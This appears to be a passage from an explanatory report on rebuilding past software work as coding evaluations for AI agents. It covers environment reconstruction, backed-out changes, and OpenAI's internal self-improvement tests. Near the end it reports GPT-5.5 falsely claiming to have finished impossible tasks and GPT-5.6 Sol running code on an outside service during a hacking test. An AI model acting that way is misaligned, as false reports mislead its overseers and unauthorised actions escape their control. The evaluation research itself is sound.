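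A larger experiment confirmed this. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) ran 709,816 builds from 17 revisions. In each revision, between 99.68% and 99.95% of the packages built successfully, and between 69% and 91% were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. In the June 2020 revision, only 6% of the Python packages were identical, because an update had changed how pip compiled Python files. An evaluator can usually ignore such differences.

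Much of the gap between 99.9% for Nix and 14% for Maven comes from what the researchers counted. The Java studies included every commit with a build configuration, even those that had never compiled. The 2024 Nix experiment included only packages that had built in 2017, and the later one included only packages whose original build results were still in the Nixpkgs cache.

Both experiments also used that cache for the builds themselves, because the Nix project's build service had stored source archives and finished packages there over the years. Each package could therefore be built separately, with its dependencies already in place, and a closed website could not cause a failure. The Maven builds had to get their dependencies from whichever servers still offered them. Malka and colleagues expect that rebuilding a whole revision without the cache would be much harder, because one failed package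 would block every package that needs it.

Nix descriptions are also more complete than Maven ones, since a Maven project may take its Java version from the machine. The experiments do not separate the benefit of the more complete description from the benefit of the stored files, but an evaluator rerunning old work needs both.

### How an agent rebuilds an environment

A fixed script fails if a project gives its build task an unusual name. A language model that can run commands and read the errors is more likely to succeed. *Repo2Run* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses GPT-4o to set up Python repositories in this way.

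1. A container starts from the standard image for Python 3.10. The agent lists the repository's files and reads those that name dependencies, such as `requirements.txt`.
2. The agent installs packages. The surrounding program saves a copy of the container before any command that might change it, and goes back to this copy if the command fails. Otherwise failed commands could leave things behind. For example, `pip install cupy` fails without working GPU software but still adds the packages numpy and fastrlock.
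3. The agent runs the project's tests with pytest, a common test program for Python.
4. If the tests cannot run, the agent reads the errors and tries something else. In one case the code needed a class called `StrEnum`, which Python has had only since version 3.11, so the agent switched to an image with Python 3.11. After a switch like this it has to begin the installation again.
5. Once the tests run, an ordinary program turns the agent's commands into a Dockerfile. It leaves out failed commands and those that only read files, and it replaces loose version requirements with the versions in the container.

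On average, the agent installed about 18 dependencies and ran the tests three or four times for each successful environment. All 420 Dockerfiles built when the ordinary program wrote them from the history, but only 82 built when Hu and colleagues had the language model write them from the same history.

Repo2Run succeeded on 361 of the 420 repositories, or 86.0%, and took 29 minutes on average for each success. SWE-agent, a general coding agent using the same model, succeeded on 9.0%. Hu and colleagues asked eight software developers to set up some of the repositories by hand. The developers needed 21 minutes on average and failed on five of the 32 assignments that Repo2Run had completed. They also failed on every repository they tried that Repo2Run had failed on.

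Step 4 is risky when restoring old work because the agent may also edit the project's code, though not its original test files. In the `StrEnum` case, it later changed a line to remove a syntax error caused by double quotes inside a formatted string. Python 3.12 accepts strings that reuse quotes in this way, so the code may have been correct and the choice of Python 3.11 wrong. In a restored work item, such an edit would change the starting code and give an AI system a slightly different task from the original programmer's. An evaluator can prevent this by comparing every tracked file with the original commit after the setup.

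Since a Dockerfile is only a recipe, an evaluator should store the finished image as well.

### How the definition of success changes the rate

Hu and colleagues counted an environment as a success if pytest could run the tests, whether or not they passed. They also recorded how many tests passed in a random sample of 50 repositories. All tests passed in 17 repositories (34%), at least half passed in 31, and fewer than a tenth passed in 15. Hu and colleagues correctly argue that a test can fail because of a bug in the project, but an evaluator must know which failures have that cause before using the environment for grading. Results from the original automated build service would show this where they survive.

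The repositories also all dated from 2024, and the team collected them that December, so their dependencies had had little time to disappear.

In *EnvBench*, Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues (2025) also tested agents with GPT-4o and got much lower success rates. The best agent set up 6.7% of 329 Python repositories and 29.5% of 665 Java or Kotlin repositories. Java and Kotlin code had to compile, while a Python setup failed if the program pyright found even one import of a missing package anywhere in the codebase. One import for an optional feature could thus fail an environment in which every test would pass. Experts who wrote setup scripts by hand met this Python standard for only 20 of 30 repositories, and the best agent met it for three.

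EnvBench also excludes the 62 Python and 309 Java or Kotlin repositories that a simple script could set up. If the best agent had also succeeded on all of those, its success rates would have been about 21% for Python and 52% for Java or Kotlin.

Repo2Run and EnvBench also both tested GPT-4o without an agent, sending it a single request for a setup script or Dockerfile and not letting it run commands. This worked for 22.1% of the repositories in Repo2Run and 5.5% of the Python repositories in EnvBench, although the EnvBench request contained more information about each project. The model and the method were nearly the same, so most of this fourfold difference probably comes from the choice of repositories and the definition of success.

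*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard closer to the minimum check for a restored task. The benchmark has 334 problem reports from 40 repositories in nine programming languages. The agent receives the code, the report and the correct fix. It has to produce a working container and write a test that fails on the old code and passes after the fix. The best of ten models, DeepSeek-v3.1, did this for 37.7% of the reports.

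The average over all the models was about 31%, and the failures show where the rest was lost:

- In 36% of cases the container image did not build.
- In 18% the agent produced no test script that could run.
- In 13% the test passed on the old code, so it did not detect the problem.
- In 3% the finished container lacked something that the test needed.

If a successful image build had been enough, the average would have been about 64%. Stronger models made fewer mistakes in the test scripts but failed to build the image about as often as weaker ones. Results also varied by programming language. Go projects, which have a uniform way of handling dependencies and running tests, reached 54.5%. Projects in C, C++, Java and Rust did worse, partly because their builds often need particular compilers and system libraries.

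An evaluator who restores a merged PR usually has the original tests, and so would avoid most of the failures in test writing. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEnvBench, a benchmark that is closer to this situation. It has 1,000 tasks from 200 repositories in ten languages, with five versions of each project, taken from issues and PRs between 2018 and 2025. It uses the tests that came with each PR and requires them to go from failing to passing.

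The team's own system, MEnvAgent, achieved the best result on MEnvBench, 41.1%, using the model Gemini 3 Flash. The tests passed with the fix applied in 52.0% of the tasks. In about a fifth of those environments, they also passed without the fix, so an empty patch would have counted as a correct solution.

| Test | Material | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | 420 new Python repositories | pytest can run the tests | 86.0% |
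| Repo2Run, stricter count | 50 of the same repositories | All the tests pass | 34% |
| EnvBench, Python | 329 repositories, without the easy ones | No import of a missing package | 6.7% |
| EnvBench, Java and Kotlin | 665 repositories, without the easy ones | The code compiles | 29.5% |
| Multi-Docker-Eval | 334 problem reports, nine languages | The agent's own test fails before the fix and passes after it | 37.7% |
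| MEnvBench | 1,000 tasks, ten languages | The PR's tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 41.1% |

Newer work has not settled on a common standard. *EnvAgent* (2026), which appeared in November, presents another benchmark called EnvBench, with 54 repositories, some of them from published research. The benchmark checks whether a container has the necessary files and settings and whether selected commands work, mostly without running the full application. A high score would not show that an old bug appears in the container.

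The models in the table are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and today's best models are far better at long command-line tasks, so the percentages probably understate what an evaluator could achieve now. A better model can find an unusual build command or an unlisted system library, but it still cannot download a package that no longer exists.

### Reusing environments and experience

Most PRs in a project need nearly the same environment as nearby PRs, so building each environment from scratch wastes time. MEnvAgent keeps a pool of environments that have already passed its checks. For a new task, it first looks for an environment from the same version of the project. If there is none, it searches all environments from the same repository, giving priority to those that are newer than the task's code but as close to it in time as possible.

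The system then runs the task's tests in the old environment. If they pass with the fix in place, it uses the environment as it is. If they fail, an agent reads the errors and adds commands, for example to install a missing package, until the tests pass. If the agent can't get them to pass, the system builds a new environment from scratch.

Guo and colleagues compared MEnvAgent with SWE-Factory, an earlier system that also builds environments in many languages. Averaged over two models, MEnvAgent met the fail-to-pass standard in 38.4% of tasks and SWE-Factory in 29.8%. MEnvAgent took about one hour per task, compared with an hour and three quarters for SWE-Factory. Reuse worked more often as the number of tasks per repository increased from one to ten. This suggests the method would suit a company with thousands of PRs from a single codebase.

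The preference for newer environments rests on the assumption that new packages usually support old code. Flask 2.2.2 is an exception, because it crashes with Werkzeug 3.0. The tests would catch a crash like this, but not every change in a library's behaviour. MEnvAgent therefore produces environments in which the tests give the right results, but the packages may not be the ones the original programmer had. An evaluator who wants higher fidelity could reuse the system libraries and compilers but reinstall the language packages with a cutoff date.

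*EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reuses written notes instead of finished environments. A language model read the records of 781 earlier setup attempts and wrote 667 short notes, each with a problem, an explanation and a command that solved it. One note covers a Rust build that failed because a shared library was missing, and gives the command that installs it. Before setting up a new repository, EnvPilot predicts likely problems from the project's files and retrieves the notes that fit. It can therefore apply one project's solution to another, which a pool of environments from the same repository does not allow.

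EnvPilot succeeded on 75% of 112 cases in nine languages. A language model judged success, mainly by checking whether the tests had run to completion, so the figure is more comparable to Repo2Run's 86% than to the fail-to-pass rates.

Agents have made it affordable to build environments in large numbers. The 2026 project OpenSWE built 45,320 of them for about $891,000, or roughly $20 each. A company testing on a few hundred work items could afford to spend much more on each environment and have an engineer check the result.

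### Private code and running services

All these experiments used public projects, and most of the packages they needed were public too. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to work that depends on a company's internal libraries and services.

The first Java study may contain the closest public equivalent of an internal library. Tufano and colleagues could not compile a single commit of 18 of the 100 Apache projects, because each of the 18 needed a larger parent project to compile. In Log4j-receivers, for instance, a developer had moved some of the build settings to the parent in one of the first commits. A company with a monorepo would have the project and its parent in the same old commit. If they are in separate repositories, somebody has to work out which versions belonged together.

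The selection rules also excluded much of what makes company code difficult. Eliseeva and colleagues left out repositories that combined several projects, because these are harder to set up and less clear to grade. They also removed every project with Docker configuration files, which programmers often use to start a database or another service alongside the code. Fu and colleagues accepted only repositories of up to 100 MB.

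Some of the failures suggest what an evaluator would encounter inside a company. Of the 59 repositories that Repo2Run could not set up, 21 needed better hardware and one needed an access token. Maes-Bermejo and colleagues found builds that needed a secret key or a password for a private package server. A company can supply its own keys and hardware, and it may still have the original build logs or be able to ask the engineers who did the work. It could therefore do better than these rates on some tasks, though it could do worse on others. None of the experiments measures either effect.

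An internal library can also be missing without the tests showing it. In the invented case of the stalled training job, suppose the company has deleted the release of the storage library that raises the new error. An agent like Repo2Run could install Python and PyTorch, find that the storage library won't import, and write a small replacement that defines little more than the error. The engineer's test uses a fake storage client, so it would still fail before her fix and pass after it, even though the library that caused the incident was gone.

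## Company reports: placing an old change back into today's codebase

A company can avoid much of this rebuilding by undoing a single old change in its current codebase, which programmers call backing out the change. The AI system then has to make that change again, working with current packages, tools and services.

### Meta's "time travel" problem

Meta backs out old changes because it can't reliably return its monorepo to an earlier date. Jha and colleagues call this the "time travel" problem and give these examples:

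- The code search and file navigation services mentioned earlier offer only a limited view of the past.
- Command-line tools and compilers come from a package system that deletes them automatically, for example after 30 to 365 days.
- The build system and the type checkers, which look for certain errors without running the code, often use precomputed indexes of the whole repository. These expire within days to weeks, and current tools may fail to build new ones for an old commit.
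- Logs and failure records from the automated build service disappear after a short time.
- Company rules may forbid running outdated code against services close to production.

Most of these obstacles result from decisions about storage, so a company could choose to keep more. Keeping more would not get around the rule about production, because even a perfect copy of the old code would not be allowed to contact the services it needs. The expiry dates also suggest how quickly a task becomes harder to restore. In the invented case of the stalled training job, an evaluator who waited two months might have the right commit but no index for it, no build logs and possibly no compiler.

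### From tens of thousands of diffs to 132 tasks

Meta built the Harvest benchmark with a method called REAP. The tasks come from conversations between developers and an AI coding assistant.

1. The development program records every keystroke and which AI-written text ends up in a merged diff, so the team can link a conversation to its result. It keeps only conversations with a single request, and only diffs that came from one conversation.
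2. A language model removes requests that tests can't grade, such as changes to documentation or to the look of a page. Other filters remove automated messages.
3. The team backs out the diff on the current repository. If later changes conflict with this, it drops the task.
4. A retrieval system proposes tests that probably relate to the diff, since running every test in the monorepo for each candidate would cost too much. It leaves out tests that are disabled, already failing or flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code.
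5. An AI agent reads the diff, searches the code and judges whether the change could affect each proposed test.
6. The remaining tests go through the three runs described earlier, on the code without the change.
7. The team regularly replaces old tasks with new ones.

Two of the researchers checked the language models' decisions by hand. They agreed with the filter for testable requests in 29 of 30 cases and with the judgments about which tests were relevant in 12 of 15. Most of the errors about tests were relevant tests that the models rejected, which reduces the number of tasks but doesn't make the grading unreliable. The samples are too small to give a precise error rate.

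Meta's pipeline reduced tens of thousands of diffs to 132 tasks. Running the steps in an alternative order gave 108. If every filter evaluated each task separately and always gave the same result, the order could not affect the number of tasks. So either some steps depend on what earlier steps leave, or the language models' answers vary between runs.

The filters remove some types of work more than others. The relevance filter kept about 84% of feature requests but only about 60% of tasks that delete unused code, because a deletion rarely has a test that fails beforehand. Vague requests, long debugging conversations and work that never led to a merged diff are missing. Jha and colleagues therefore describe their results as applying to the testable part of the work, which probably has clearer requests than the rest.

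Five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. With 132 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about ±8.5 percentage points. Comparisons between models are more precise because all the models were tested on the same tasks, but a gap of two or three points could still be due to chance.

Harvest's tasks are also more representative of work that AI systems already do than of the staff's work in general. Every task began as one request to an AI assistant that led to a merged change, so problems on which the assistant made no progress are absent. In an earlier version of the paper, *ProdCodeBench*, about 65% of the diffs were entirely AI-written. For those tasks, the benchmark partly measures whether a model can repeat what it or a similar model has already done.

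### Databricks uses recent changes and checks them by hand

Databricks, a data and AI company, simplifies the problem by picking changes so recent that little needs restoring. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* (Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, July 2026) describes tasks made from the company's own pull requests. The agent starts from the repository as it stood before the change, but at first some agents could find the solution in later commits.

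Databricks engineers merge thousands of changes a day, so the team could be selective. It chose PRs that people had written, that had good tests and that affected only a few modules, and it tried to cover the usual range of work, from server code to web pages and build settings. Leaving out fully AI-generated changes avoids the repetition in Meta's tasks. The team says it chose recent PRs because they reflect the frameworks and conventions now in use, but recent code is also more likely to work with current tools. The agents could use all the common tools that Databricks engineers have.

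Meta keeps each developer's request word for word, while Databricks rewrites the PR description to give the problem and any constraints but not the solution or the reasons for it. For the stalled training job, this would avoid giving away the diagnosis. The rewritten request is less realistic, though, because its writer already knows the answer and decides how much to reveal.

The build system determines which tests depend on the changed files, and the team runs all of them. This is more reliable than asking a model to guess the relevant tests, as long as the build files declare dependencies correctly. Limiting tasks to a few modules probably keeps the number of tests manageable.

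Scripts and AI prepared the candidate tasks, but people evaluated every one. They rewrote some tests by hand because the originals were too lax or accepted only one implementation. One test required an exact string, and its replacement checks the program's behaviour. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 87% of the tasks and Sonnet 5 81%. These scores can't be compared with Meta's because the tasks, requests and tests differ.

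### Rebuilding changes that no longer reverse cleanly

Recent changes are easy to reverse, but older ones are harder because the code around them keeps changing. *SWE-smith* (2025), which describes a way to produce training tasks for coding agents, reports that Git's command for reversing a patch failed on most old pull requests. An inspection of 100 patches from sqlfluff, a program that checks database queries, found that most of the changes were still in the code, but the command failed because other edits had moved them to different lines or files.

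*SWE-smith* gives a language model the old diff and the current file, and asks for a version of the file without the change. In a trial with 100 randomly selected Django tasks from SWE-bench, this method recreated 92. In 84 of these, the same tests failed as in the original task. In the other eight, only some of those tests failed, because programmers had since removed the rest.

Change2Task, from Microsoft Research, extends this idea. It starts with a current version of the project that builds and passes its tests, then tries three ways of removing the old change:

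1. **Patch reversal.** Git applies the old patch backwards.
2. **Code mapping.** A program looks in the current file for the block of code that the PR introduced, allowing for different indentation. If the block occurs exactly once, the program replaces it with the earlier version.
3. **Agent reconstruction.** An AI agent reads the PR and the current code and removes the behaviour that the PR added. If a check fails, the agent learns why and tries again, up to four attempts in total.

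The system requires the target tests to pass, fail and pass again. It also rejects a task if the reference solution changes fewer than half as many lines as the original PR or more than two and a half times as many. Without this size check, an agent could make the tests fail by breaking a single line, which would turn a large feature request into a trivial repair.

Qi and colleagues give an example from Towncrier, a program that assembles release notes. An old PR changed 160 lines in four files to let users choose a section when they create a note. Programmers later restructured the command and added an option for sub-issues. The agent changed 121 lines in two files to remove the section feature but keep the newer option. Four tests then failed, and 16 tests of nearby behaviour still passed. Returning to the old commit would have removed the sub-issue option as well.

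The three methods differ greatly in how much old work they can recover. All of these results come from the same 621 bug fixes in public projects:

| Method | Tasks recreated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patch reversal alone | 81 | 13.0% |
| SWE-smith's method | 387 | 62.3% |
| Change2Task, all three steps | 500 | 80.5% |

SWE-smith's method did better in its own trial, but that covered only Django. Qi and colleagues also imposed more checks on each task.

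Change2Task recreated 900 of 1,130 changes after the team expanded the set to include new features, test writing, security repairs and moves to a new programming interface. This 80% success rate leaves out records lost earlier. The team began with 1,783 records and dropped 288 because it had no current version of the project that would run. Overall, about half of the original records became tasks.

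Only 95 of the 900 tasks came from plain patch reversal, and only one of those was a new feature. This matters for Meta because it drops every diff it can't back out cleanly. Its diffs are probably much newer than those in the public collections, so it should lose fewer. But as tasks age, the ones that can still be backed out will increasingly be small changes in code nobody has touched since.

### Compared with restoring the old version

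Qi and colleagues also tried to set up the original version for each of the 1,130 changes, using an automated system, RepoLaunch. This worked for 875, almost as many as the 900 that Change2Task recreated. Both methods worked for 680, and at least one worked for 1,095, or 97%. For public projects, then, an evaluator who wants to include old work should use both.

Sharing environments saves time, though less money than one might expect:

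| For 900 tasks | One environment per task | Shared current environments |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 900 | 388 |
| Setup time | 3,240 hours | 1,349 hours |
| Storage | 5,580 GB | 1,607 GB |
| Automation and model use | $567 | $1,183 |
| Total cost | $1,917 | $1,710 |

The agents that rebuild the changes use up most of the savings, so only 23 cents per task is saved overall. The benefit depends on how many tasks share an environment. The 500 bug fixes needed 116 environments, while each of the 100 interface changes needed its own. A company with one monorepo could in principle run far more tasks in each environment.

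To test whether tasks stay equally difficult after the move to current code, Qi and colleagues gave four coding agents one attempt at each version of all 900 tasks. The agents solved 1,478 of 3,600 (41.1%) on the original code and the same number on the current code. In 89.7% of the pairs of attempts, the agent solved both versions or neither. Of the remaining pairs, 186 were solved only on the original code and 186 only on the current code. Some of these differences must be chance, because agents don't always get the same result on the same task. A second experiment, with 200 tasks and three attempts at each version, gave 975 solutions on the original code and 977 on the current code.

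This is the best evidence that backing out need not distort scores. On average, newer surrounding code made these tasks neither harder nor easier. The result applies only to tasks that had passed the checks for size and meaning, all from public Python and Java projects. Models may also have seen the published fixes in training, which could help with both versions and hide a difference between them. The experiment did not test investigations that depend on old logs or services, where moving to current code could matter much more.

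### A thousand tasks from private repositories

Qi and colleagues then made 1,000 tasks from 11 private repositories, where simple methods rarely worked. Patch reversal produced 20 tasks, code mapping produced one, and an agent had to rebuild the other 979.

The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved only 14.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 27.2% of the first batch of 500 tasks and 2.0% of the second. Two thirds of the second batch came from a single repository, which supplied only a fifth of the first, so the low overall score does not by itself show that private code is much harder than public code.

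The task descriptions and limits could also explain part of the low score. For 727 tasks, the description was a tidied-up PR title, which often leaves out details that the hidden tests require. Each attempt was limited to 12 turns and 30 minutes. Agents also haven't tried the private tasks on the original code, so these tasks lack the comparison that supports the public ones. We therefore can't tell from the score how much of the difficulty comes from the work itself rather than the way the tasks were made.

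### Putting deleted code back

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a related method to test whether AI systems can clean up obsolete code. They compare the newest version of a public Python project with versions up to 750 commits older, then put back between 100 and 600 lines that programmers had deleted, without changing the current code. If this makes at least one test file fail, they have a candidate task. The AI system has to find the old code and remove it, and the reference solution deletes the inserted lines.

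All tasks from one version share an environment, as in Change2Task, and a set of tests. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 23% of the 200 tasks, which cover 34 projects.

No programmer had to do these tasks in this form. In the original projects, people usually removed old code when they replaced it, but these tasks put it back beside code written much later. The score therefore measures how well an AI system can clean up code, not whether it could redo particular past work.

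RepoClean takes two precautions that would also suit an evaluator who backs out changes. It gives the AI system a new repository with a single commit, so there is no history to search. It also sets the same modification time on every project file, since a recent time would reveal which files the evaluator had edited.

### What changes around the missing code

If the evaluator removes the engineer's twelve-line data loader fix from today's codebase, a year after the training job stalled, the loader can still send requests that the current storage service accepts, the compiler is available, and code search works. A restored copy of the old environment might lack all three.

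The surroundings have changed in other ways, however:

- The storage team may have fixed its library so that it no longer raises the new error. The engineer's test would give the same results as before, but a real job would no longer hang. An AI system that tried to reproduce the fault would find nothing wrong.
- Other programmers may have copied her retry code into similar loaders. The AI system could find it there and copy it back, which makes the task easier.
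- The loader may have doubled in size, which makes the cause harder to find.
- Code search may still show the fixed loader, because the evaluator has removed the fix only from the AI system's own copy.

Jha and colleagues warn of a similar leak. A tool that displays local changes could show the reversed patch, and an AI system can read the solution from it.

Old requests can also become confusing. Many of Meta's developers ask the assistant to investigate something that a recent change has broken, but a year later that change is no longer recent. Line numbers in old bug reports also no longer match the code, as *SWE-smith* points out. It suggests using an environment from closer to the date of the report, although it did not test this. A company could keep one environment per month or quarter and back out each change from the first environment dated after it. The code would then match the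 request more closely, and many tasks could still share an environment.

Files that a developer never committed are missing under either method. Meta plans to restore them from recorded snapshots of developers' workspaces.

### Rolling and frozen task sets

A rolling set, unlike a frozen one, replaces its tasks from time to time. Meta renews Harvest because old tasks stop working and the filters leave so few tasks. New tasks also reflect current work, and models have not seen them in training. This last advantage is smaller for private code, which outside AI developers normally can't train on, but it would matter to an AI company that trains models on its own repository.

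Renewing its tasks doesn't stop a company from choosing between two models today, since both get the same tasks. Comparing results over time is harder. *ProdCodeBench* first reported solve rates from 53.2% to 72.2% for four models, and later 42.9% to 58.2% for five. The team had changed the pipeline and the tasks in between, so the drop is not evidence that models got worse.

An agent's score can depend on which tasks are chosen. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, tested an agent on 178 bugs from Google's monorepo. With 20 attempts per bug, it produced a fix that passed the tests for 25.6% of the 78 bugs reported by people and 73% of the 100 reported by automated tools, or about 52% overall. If the next set had 100 bugs from people and 78 from tools, an agent with the same success rate on each type would score about 46%.

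Rondon and colleagues kept their set fixed partly for this reason. They argue that measurements of progress aren't repeatable if they use new random samples from the bug tracker. All the fixes date from 26 June to 30 August 2024. The team ran the tests before and after each real fix, removed flaky cases and reviewed the bugs by hand. The paper appeared only months later, in January 2025, so it doesn't show whether such a set would still run after several years in a monorepo.

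A frozen set also makes careful checking more worthwhile, because people can correct a bad test once and use it for years. A company that renews its tasks has to repeat much of the work that Databricks did by hand. An outside auditor can also rerun a frozen set to confirm an earlier result.

Freezing an old codebase also takes maintenance. *SWE-bench* (2023) copied each project's repository on the day it collected the tasks, so that later changes to the original could not remove the commits the tasks needed. The packages need similar protection, as the experiments with old builds showed.

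A company can combine the two approaches. Jha and colleagues suggest comparing results over time on tasks that stay in the set through several renewals. But if only 30 tasks remain, a solve rate of 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Those tasks will also tend to come from parts of the codebase that change little, and each new snapshot puts them in different surrounding code. A company could instead run last year's model on this year's tasks, if that model is still available.

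*A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) freezes one version of a repository and turns PRs merged after that date into tasks. All the tasks can share one environment, and the starting code can't contain their solutions. But the surrounding code is older than what the programmer saw, whereas in today's codebase it would be newer. A PR makes no sense as a task if it fixes a bug introduced after the freeze, so the method works best for PRs merged soon afterwards.

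A company could also save each task while it is new, when the compiler, indexes and build logs still exist and the change can usually be reverted without conflicts. Storing the compiler, indexes and logs in one image, with the code as the AI system will see it, would keep the task available after Meta's 30 or 365 days have passed. Software in the image would still call services that continue to change, so the evaluator would need stand-ins for them.

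## AI developers' tests built from their own past research work

An AI company has another reason to rerun its own past work. A model that can do what the company's research engineers do could help build its successors, and the company would want to know this before release. OpenAI publishes the results of such tests in system cards, its reports on each model's abilities and safety. It rates a model as High in "AI self-improvement" if the model is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer.

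Tasks that are too hard are a bigger problem here than in most tests, because OpenAI takes low scores as evidence that a model is below the High level. A task that nobody could solve in the restored environment therefore makes a model look safer than it is.

### From OpenAI PRs to Monorepo-Bench

OpenAI's older test of this kind is OpenAI PRs, which uses pull requests by its own employees. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), on the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, describes three steps:

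1. The evaluator checks out the branch of an OpenAI repository as it was before the pull request and gives the agent a prompt describing the required changes.
2. The agent edits the files, using Python and command-line tools.
3. Hidden unit tests, which the agent never sees, grade the result. The attempt succeeds only if every test for the task passes.

People write the prompts, the tests and some hints, so they can make sure the prompt mentions everything the tests require, which an original PR description may not do. OpenAI does not explain what the hints contain. A hint about an unusual build command would make up for a gap in the environment, while a hint naming the faulty function would give the agent part of the solution.

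The first step restores the tracked files. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the packages, compilers and internal libraries also date from the time of the PR. In the invented case of the stalled training job, the engineer's laptop test would make a good task of this kind because it needs no cluster or remote service. A change to how 256 GPUs exchange data would be a poor fit, since its main effect appears only on a cluster.

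By April 2026 OpenAI was using a test called Monorepo-Bench. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same three steps as for OpenAI PRs, in nearly the same words, and people again write the prompts, tests and hints. Monorepo-Bench is therefore almost certainly OpenAI PRs under a new name or a direct successor. The tasks may still differ, because OpenAI took the older ones "directly from internal OpenAI pull requests" but describes the newer ones as "pull-request style contributions" in a large internal repository. OpenAI does not explain the connection, so it would be risky to treat scores on the two tests as one series.

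On OpenAI PRs, GPT-5.2-Codex scored the same as the general model GPT-5.2-Thinking. On Monorepo-Bench, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than the models OpenAI compared it with. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) dropped Monorepo-Bench because it was becoming saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models well.

A test can become saturated well below 100%. If a fifth of the tasks need a missing package or have tests that reject correct solutions, scores will stop rising at about 80%, however good the models are. An evaluator can look for this by manually checking the tasks that no model has solved.

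### The 20 problems of OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI-Proof Q&A covers the kind of investigation that a merged PR doesn't record. Its 20 problems come from OpenAI's own research and engineering, and each delayed a major project by at least a day. Some affected large training runs or product launches. The test is called "OpenAI-Proof" because each problem took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve.

The problems include unexpected slowdowns, strange measurements during training and subtle bugs. The model gets a container with the code and the files left by the training run, such as logs and experiment data. It must find and explain the cause. OpenAI reports the results as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

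In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In April 2026 it compared three models, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score, 5.8%. The newer GPT-5.5 did not beat it.

### How to read a score of 5.8% after the withdrawal

OpenAI withdrew the test in July 2026 after a review found that some of the problems were "not solvable under test conditions", which made the overall results harder to interpret. OpenAI did not say how many problems were unsolvable or why, and it repeated this brief explanation when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

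The published score of 5.8% on 20 problems is an average of 1.16 solved problems. Each problem could contribute at most 5%, so if OpenAI graded each answer as right or wrong, the model solved at least two different problems at least once. Unless it got those answers by lucky guesses, at most 18 of the problems were unsolvable.

| Unsolvable problems, out of 20 | Highest possible score | GPT-5.3-Codex's solve rate on the rest |
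|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 75% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 11.6% |
| 15 | 25% | 23.2% |
| 18 | 10% | 58% |

OpenAI's word "some" suggests a number nearer the top of the table. Even if half the problems were unsolvable, the model would still have failed nearly nine in ten attempts at the others. So the earlier conclusion that these models were poor at such diagnoses is probably right, but 5.8% underestimates their ability by an unknown amount.

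Unsolvable problems affect comparisons between models less, because they lower every model's score equally. But these comparisons depend on fewer problems than the published total suggests. With ten solvable problems, a difference of one problem is a tenth of the achievable score, so GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over GPT-5.5 is very weak evidence that it is the better model.

The fault matters more for the safety decision. In both December and April, OpenAI wrote that performance on four self-improvement tests, including OpenAI-Proof Q&A, allowed it to rule out High capability. But a much better model would also have failed the unsolvable problems, so those failures were not evidence against High capability. The decision for GPT-5.5 may well have been correct, and it had other support, including a score of about 50% on a separate debugging test, but less than four tests would normally provide.

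A problem that OpenAI's staff solved can become unsolvable in a container that lacks information they had. Suppose an evaluator turned the stalled training job into a question for this test and saved the code and the 256 logs but not the call stacks. The logs show a timeout at rank 17, which is a false lead. A model might still suspect the data loader from reading the code, but nothing in the container would show that rank 203 was stuck there. Or the container might include the call stacks but not the storage library, so the model could find the stuck loader but not the new type of error. The expected answer might also depend on something an engineer learned from a colleague.

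The minimum check of a restored task would not catch this, because there is no patch to apply and no test to run. Bercovich's standard for diagnosis tasks suggests a substitute, in which someone who knows the answer retraces the investigation and points to the file in the container that supports each step. The evaluator can also ask a model the question without giving it the container. If the model answers correctly, the wording probably reveals the cause. The best check would be to have an engineer who has never seen the problem try to solve it with only the container, although this would take a day or more per problem.

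Unsolvable tasks can also change how a model behaves. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and OpenAI reports that the model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of attempts. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to an impossible task by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. Evaluators who leave broken tasks in a test may therefore see more dishonesty or rule-breaking than the same model would show on working tasks.

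### 41 bugs from research experiments

The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation is OpenAI's newest test based on past work, and OpenAI has so far kept it through the changes to its test suite. It contains 41 real bugs that came from OpenAI's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six auditing tasks, in which the model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or a faulty training environment that staff had found in a real experiment. The prompt does not specify what to look for.

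| Model | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Median of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | July 2026 | Clearly better than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 78.05%, clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol |

According to OpenAI, even 78.05% is below the level that would indicate High capability.

78.05% is 32 out of 41, so OpenAI probably counted each bug as solved or unsolved. The April median does not match a whole number of bugs, which suggests partial credit or an average over several attempts, so the two figures may not be fully comparable. A sample of 41 has a margin of error of about ±13 points, but the 27.5-point difference is still too large to be mostly chance.

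A high score is also evidence that the restored environment works. If GPT-6 Astra solved 32 bugs, at least those 32 were solvable with what OpenAI had restored, and at most nine were not. A low score doesn't provide this evidence, so the faults in OpenAI-Proof Q&A could stay hidden while every model scored close to zero. A high score can still be misleading, because the restored files might contain the answer, for example in a later commit or a researcher's note. Only checking the files or the model's steps would reveal that.

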